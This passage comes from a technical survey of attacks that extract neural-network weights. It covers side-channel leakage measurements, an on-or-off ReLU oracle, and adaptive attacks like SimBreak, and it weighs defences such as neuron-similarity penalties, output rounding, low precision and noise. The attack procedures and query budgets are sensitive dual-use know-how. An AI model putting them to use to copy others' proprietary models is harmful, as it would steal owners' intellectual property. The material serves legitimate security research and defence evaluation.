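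Deeper layers are also harder to extract because their values vary less from one image to the next. If an input to a neuron is always zero, the corresponding weight never affects the total and the attacker can't recover it. For VGG-11, approximate extraction took 500 measurements for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Real photographs worked better than random noise because they produced more varied values. In convolutional layers, measuring each weight at the position in the image where its inputs varied most also helped.

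Physical measurements can also leave the sign of a neuron's first weight ambiguous. If all the neuron's inputs are positive, as they often are after a ReLU, reversing that sign changes the number of ones in the binary product by the same amount every time. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so the attacker can't tell the two signs apart. The attacker can correct the sign by trying to recover the next layer, where a wrong choice makes the predictions fit the measurements less well.

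Rounding also makes many errors harmless, because a slightly wrong weight often leaves the rounded total unchanged. A ReLU removes other errors, because it outputs zero for any negative number. Approximate copies can therefore work well, which supports part of the argument by Batina and colleagues. Their claim of linear scaling looks much weaker, at least for the number of measurements. Their networks had at most five layers with weights, too few to show how that number grows with depth.

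Noise makes the attack far harder. The team simulated 12.24 million measurements of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, with a noise level that reproduced BarraCUDA's success rates. When the network had random weights and the attack was given all earlier values, it recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. On a trained version, without those values, it recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's. Tests on random networks can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be against a trained network.

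### Asking only whether a ReLU is on

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) learned much less from each measurement of the leakage. Their method needs what cryptographers call an oracle, a source that answers one fixed question, in this case whether two ReLUs are in the same state.

The targeted ReLU program always takes the same time to run, to guard against timing attacks. But it combines the neuron's input with a 32-bit mask, which is all ones if the neuron is on and all zeros if it is off. This difference affects the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Sorting measurements of these emissions into two groups separates the two states, although the attacker doesn't yet know which group is "on".

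The earlier neuron P, whose input is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, shows how one bit is enough. P is in different states at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and repeatedly halving the distance between them finds the critical point (0.5, 0). A second search, between (0, 1) and (2, 1), finds (1, 1). These two points determine P's signature, as in the refinement step of the 2020 attack. The attacker found them without using the network's output and already knows that both belong to P, so the computationally intensive step of sorting critical points by neuron and layer is unnecessary.

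Once a layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs and treat the next layer as a new one-layer problem, regardless of the layers that follow. For example, max pooling can hide a ReLU's switch from the network's output, but the chip still computes the ReLU, so the attacker can still measure the switch. Average pooling has no parameters, so the attacker can calculate its effect.

Signs are also easier to find with the oracle than from outputs. The oracle shows which neurons in a layer are in the same state, so the attacker only has to test which of the two groups is "on", however many neurons the layer has. If the attacker picks the wrong group, no single set of weights can fit the resulting inputs at the next layer's critical points.

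The last layer has no ReLU, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it to match the network's labels. The table gives their results. The first two networks used 64-bit numbers and the others 32-bit.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in hidden layers | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-2-2-1 | 2,059 | about 140,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.5% |
| 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 935,370 | about 77 million | 10⁻⁸ | 97.2% |
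| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 1,721,802 | about 67 million | 4.9 | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | about 400,000 | 0.05 | 88.4% |

MobileNet is a convolutional design for small devices, and the shortened version has 12 layers with weights, plus average pooling. Most of the extracted copy's disagreement with the original came from the last layer. With the true last layer in place, agreement rose to 99.56%. A copy trained only on the labels from the same queries reached 21.1%. In the largest network, at least one hidden weight was off by 4.9, so the attack did not recover every weight accurately, even though the labels usually agreed.

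All the results in the table come from simulations with an error-free oracle. The physical experiment measured the states of 12 neurons on a microcontroller, and a single measurement gave the right state 85.9% of the time. Matching neurons' states to find their signs worked 99.7% of the time.

Locating one critical point takes about 40 answers, and one wrong answer can spoil it, so at 85.9% accuracy per answer, only 0.2% of the points would be right. The team calculated that a majority vote over 13 measurements would make each answer 99.9% reliable and 96.1% of the points correct. For the 935,370-parameter network, this would take about a billion measurements. A first-layer neuron with 3,072 inputs needs at least 3,072 critical points, and about 120 of those would still be wrong, enough to ruin an ordinary least-squares fit. Using more measurements in each vote would help if their errors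 are independent. The team also suggested a fitting method that tolerates wrong points, but hadn't tested it.

### Which obstacles remain

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* mentions the on-or-off approach but doesn't test it. Its objections apply only in part.

Collisions between neighbouring weights are less of a problem, because the attacker calculates weights from the positions of critical points, which can be far apart. But rounding limits how precisely the attacker can locate these points, and the errors grow from layer to layer. In the simulated MobileNet attack with 32-bit numbers, the largest weight error was about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The 16-bit format in the other simulations is about 8,000 times coarser than the 32-bit format, and Coqueret and colleagues did not test any format below 32 bits.

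The lack of variety in deep layers is still a problem. Some neurons almost never switch, and others have an input that is almost always zero, which can raise the number of queries tenfold. The attacker can recover some of these weights through the next layer, much as in cross-layer extraction from labels. The oracle has an advantage over attacks that measure slopes because its equations can combine points from anywhere in the input space, while those attacks need enough independent directions around a critical point.

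Noise remains the most serious obstacle, since a single wrong bit can lead a search to the wrong place. The microcontroller also computed its ReLUs one at a time, whereas a graphics processor computes many at once. Coqueret and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could tell apart the measurements of ReLUs computed together.

The two sets of simulations also used different networks. The on-or-off attack reached 12 layers only in a network with 5,234 parameters, while the classifiers that resisted direct weight recovery had millions. The on-or-off attack may work better than direct weight recovery on deep networks, but nobody has shown this on a network with millions of parameters, even with a perfect oracle.

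Device manufacturers could make both approaches harder. Batina and colleagues proposed shuffling the order of the multiplications, so that a given weight is used at a different time in each run, or mixing random numbers into the calculations to hide the true values. Either defence would slow the device. Shuffling the order of the neurons should also disrupt the on-or-off attack, which relies on knowing which neuron's state each measurement shows, but Coqueret and colleagues did not test that defence.

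## Training a network to resist extraction

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) defend a network by changing how its owner trains it, rather than by shuffling calculations on a device or withholding scores from an online service's users. The owner has to train the network again, but the method adds no work when the network answers queries. Kurian and Aysu call it the first defence against cryptanalytic parameter extraction, although others had already tried to stop weight theft by different means. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists a 2020 protection against extraction and a method that disguises a network's structure.

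### Making neurons alike

The attacks tell neurons apart by their weights. Kurian and Aysu therefore add a penalty during training for differences between neurons in the same layer:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The task loss measures the network's mistakes, wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The published formula sums over only pairs of neighbouring neurons, but the accompanying text describes a sum over every pair, which makes 28 pairs in a layer of eight neurons. An owner can also apply the penalty to the first layer alone, or to a random subset of pairs.

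To see the intended effect, take the earlier neuron P, with input 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and outgoing weight 3. Add a neuron T with input 2.02x₁ − x₂ − 1 and outgoing weight 2. At P's critical point (1, 1), T's input is only 0.02. An attacker who measures the gradient 0.1 to either side along x₁ crosses both borders, and sees a jump of

3·(2, −1) + 2·(2.02, −1) = (10.04, −5)

The ratio of the two entries is −0.498. P's true ratio is −0.5 and T's is −0.495, so the attacker gets a blend of the two instead of either true ratio.

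Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on 13 networks with 784 inputs, two to eight hidden layers and at most 128 neurons per layer. They used the attack program from *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, which extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours. It had not extracted any of the protected networks after 48 hours, when they stopped. The table shows the seven networks trained on handwritten digits, two of which differ only in their random seed.

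| Hidden layers | Extraction time without defence | Accuracy without defence | Change with defence | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 14 minutes | 70.34% | −0.32% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 of 16 | 23 minutes | 74.40% | +0.74% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 of 16 | 46 minutes | 84.93% | +0.43% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 of 16 | 3.1 hours | 88.67% | −0.92% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 of 32 | 48 minutes | 86.37% | +0.83% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 of 64 | 1.8 hours | 91.41% | −0.37% | 10⁻⁶ |
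| 2 of 64 | 1.6 hours | 91.48% | −0.31% | 10⁻⁶ |

The changes are small, but these classifiers are weak, whereas the digit network that Batina and colleagues copied was 98% accurate. A penalty might reduce accuracy more in a network that makes better use of its neurons. The other six networks learned random data, so they have no meaningful accuracy to lose. These six include the only networks with 128 neurons per layer, which needed a λ of 0.1.

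### The formula for an attack's chance of success

A failed 48-hour run doesn't show that a longer one would fail, so Kurian and Aysu also derived a formula for the attack's chance of success. They reason that the attack can isolate a neuron only where it and its neighbour are in different states, which happens between their two borders. The chance of success is then the share of the input space that lies between the borders. For N inputs that range from l to u, they bound it by

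(|K₁| + … + |K_{N−1}|)/2 · (u² + l²)/(u − l)²

Each Kᵢ is the difference between the two neurons' ratios of weight i to the last weight. The formula leaves out the biases. The value for a whole layer comes from the pair of neurons that differ most.

For P and T, the ratios of the first weight to the second are −2 and −2.02, so |K₁| is 0.02. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the bound is 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. For the digit network with eight hidden layers, the defence reduced the figure from 0.74 to 0.0017.

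Oddly, the formula depends on how you number the inputs. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the bound for P and T from 0.5% to 0.12%, although the network and the attack are the same.

A more serious problem is that the attacker starts on P's border and chooses the size of the step, rather than waiting for a random input to land between the borders. At (1, 1), any step along x₁ shorter than about 0.0099 leaves T on, and the gradient jumps by exactly (6, −3), which is P's contribution alone. With steps of 10⁻⁵, T interferes only where x₁ is within about 0.001 of zero. If P's critical points are spread evenly over x₁ from −1 to 1, T interferes at one in a thousand of them. So the formula gives a chance of at most 0.5% in a case where the attacker can isolate P at 99.9% of its critical points.

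### Why identical neurons hide nothing

Two identical neurons always switch together, but the attacker can still recover their signature. If T had the same weights as P, the jump would be (3 + 2)·(2, −1) = (10, −5), and the ratio would be −0.5, which is correct. The attacker can replace both with one neuron whose outgoing weight is 5, and the copy gives the same output on every input. Kurian and Aysu use identical neurons to explain the defence, but they conclude that the attacker recovers a wrong signature because the measured jump mixes both neurons. The formula also wrongly gives the attacker zero chance of success in this case.

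The 2024 program would still fail on such a network because it keeps searching until it has found as many different signatures as the layer has neurons. An attacker who knows about the defence can change that stopping rule.

The defence therefore has to rely on neurons that are similar but not identical. Making them more similar makes them harder to separate, but it also makes a single blended neuron a better substitute for both. Suppose the attacker can't separate P and T, and replaces them with ReLU(10.04x₁ − 5x₂ − 5). This blended neuron matches their combined output wherever both are on or both are off. Between their borders, its error is at most 0.024 for inputs from −1 to 1, while the combined output goes up to about 10. With 64-bit outputs and steps of 10⁻⁵, the neurons would have to be so alike to prevent separation that merging them would hardly change the output.

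It's also unclear how far the penalty really makes neurons parallel. Dividing a layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves every border where it was, but cuts the first layer's penalty to a hundredth. Training can therefore reduce the penalty just by shrinking the weights. Kurian and Aysu report that the first-layer weights ranged from −2.5 to 2.5 in an unprotected network and from −0.2 to 0.2 in a protected one, and take this as evidence of similarity. Shrinking alone could produce much the same picture. (They give the variances as 0.43 and 0.08, but numbers between −0.2 and 0.2 can't have a variance above 0.04, so these are probably standard deviations.)

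They acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve "theoretical security" and that the attack still takes polynomial time. In the November 2025 press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, on AlphaGalileo, Aysu expected attackers to eventually find a way round the defence.

### An attack that adapts

A year later, Wu and colleagues checked how often a measurement crossed two borders at once in the protected digit networks that Kurian and Aysu had released. At each step size, they made about 1.6 million probes around critical points in six networks. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no probe switched two first-layer neurons. Even with steps of 0.001, only about 1% did.

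Since the measurements were clean, the program must have failed later. Wu and colleagues traced the failure to the step that groups measurements by neuron. With 784 inputs, the old matching rule needs only ten weight ratios to agree, even if the other 774 are completely different. One false match also merges two whole groups. The rule made no false matches in unprotected networks with two hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, but it made between 83 and 50,074 in the protected versions, involving every neuron in the first layer.

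Digit images may make such matches especially easy to produce, because their corner pixels are nearly always blank. The weights on those pixels barely affect the task loss, so even a tiny penalty could pull them together. That would help explain why a λ of 10⁻⁹ was enough.

The replacement rule, SimBreak, finds the single factor that best scales one measurement to the other across all the weights they share, then checks the remaining mismatch. It applies the same factor to the biases, which separates neurons whose borders are parallel but in different places. With this change, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks, compared with none before, and the largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

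Wu and colleagues recovered only the first layer's signatures, not its signs or any later layers, so the extraction is incomplete. Signs could be harder to find in these networks, since the neuron wiggle already had difficulty with similar neurons. But the first layers have far fewer neurons than inputs, so an attacker could solve the system of equations instead, although nearly parallel neurons would make the solution more sensitive to errors. Kurian and Aysu argued for protecting only the first layer on the grounds that an attacker who can't recover it can't start on the second, but SimBreak removes most of that obstacle.

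Neither team tested the newer attacks. Kurian and Aysu considered attackers who see only labels, but did not test such attacks. Label-only attacks also have to sort their measurements by neuron, so similar neurons might disrupt that sorting too, at least until someone adjusts it.

The defence's effect on accuracy in larger networks is also unknown. Accuracy could fall, because the digit networks needed a λ a thousand times higher with 64 neurons per layer than with 8, and a layer of identical neurons can do no more than a single neuron. The penalty takes little computation even in large networks, because the sum over all pairs of n neurons equals n Σ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σwᵢ‖². Kurian and Aysu argue that the defence would extend to convolutional networks and language models, but they tested it on neither.

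### Rounding the outputs

Rounding the network's outputs is a simpler defence, and its effect on both attackers and users is easier to measure. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested it on small ReLU networks in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course report. They first ran the 2020 attack unchanged, which succeeded in eight of nine runs without rounding. They then adapted the attack to measure slopes over longer intervals and tried it on networks with one hidden layer.

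| Outputs rounded to multiples of | Average relative error for users | Successes, 2020 attack | Successes, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.00003 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.008 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

As with SimBreak, the defence in the first row seems to work perfectly and have no drawbacks until the attacker responds to it. The third row is more encouraging for the defender, since few users would notice an error of 0.1%.

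However, the adapted attack was judged by a lenient standard, counting as a success if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies had errors of about 10⁻⁴, and some were off by 10% or more. Rounding therefore made the copies much less precise even where it didn't stop the attack.

One result from Noman and colleagues suggests that rounding to multiples of 0.008 is not safe, although they consider it so. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack produced a copy with an error of about 11% at that setting. The attack failed only when they rounded to multiples of 0.125.

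Rounding a network's stored weights protects it much less than rounding its outputs, because a ReLU network with rounded weights still has sharp bends and precise outputs. The 2020 attack still worked on networks with 16-bit weights but failed at 8 bits.

### Calculating with less precision

A network that uses 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic rounds at every step. Abad and colleagues measured how this rounding affects the recovery of single neurons in networks trained on digits, with one hidden layer. The table gives the share of attempted crossings that yielded a usable measurement. It also gives the largest error in a neuron's weights and bias, after scaling the weights to length 1, as a median across trials.

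| Arithmetic | Usable crossings | Error, 2020 method | Error, all outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At 16 bits, the typical recovered direction was at least 48° from the true one with every method tested, which is too inaccurate to use for the next layer.

Yet Zheng and colleagues extracted 16-bit Transformer blocks with up to a million parameters. Even in the coarser BF16 format, the output error was at most 0.8%, roughly the size of the format's own rounding error. Their method avoided tiny steps. For blocks with gated units, they trained an oversized network to imitate the feed-forward part over a wide range of inputs, calculated second derivatives from that network's weights, and used them to find the real block's parameters. The blocks were synthetic, so the two results aren't directly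 comparable, but they suggest that 16-bit arithmetic stops methods that depend on small differences rather than extraction in general.

Low precision might also make similar neurons work as a defence after all, because it forces the attacker to take longer steps, and a step of 0.1 blended P and T. None of these teams tested the two defences together.

### Adding noise

Adding noise to a network's answers would break the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, but Noman and colleagues point out that an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers if the noise is independent each time and averages to zero. They didn't measure how well this works. Averaging n answers divides the noise by √n, so reducing noise of 0.001 to the 10⁻⁸ that the 2020 attack needs would take 10 billion repeats of every query.

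Longer steps require far fewer queries. With noise of 0.001 in each output, a slope measured over an interval of 0.1 has a typical error of about 0.014, and averaging 100 repeats reduces that to 0.0014. A provider could return the same noise whenever a customer repeats an input, but the attacker could then average over nearby inputs in the same flat region.

Noise of 0.001 would make little difference to most users, except where two classes are almost tied. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with limits on the number of queries, because their adapted attack needs so many. On their widest network, with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 7.7 million queries at the finest rounding. With rounding to multiples of 0.008, it used 47.8 million and still failed.
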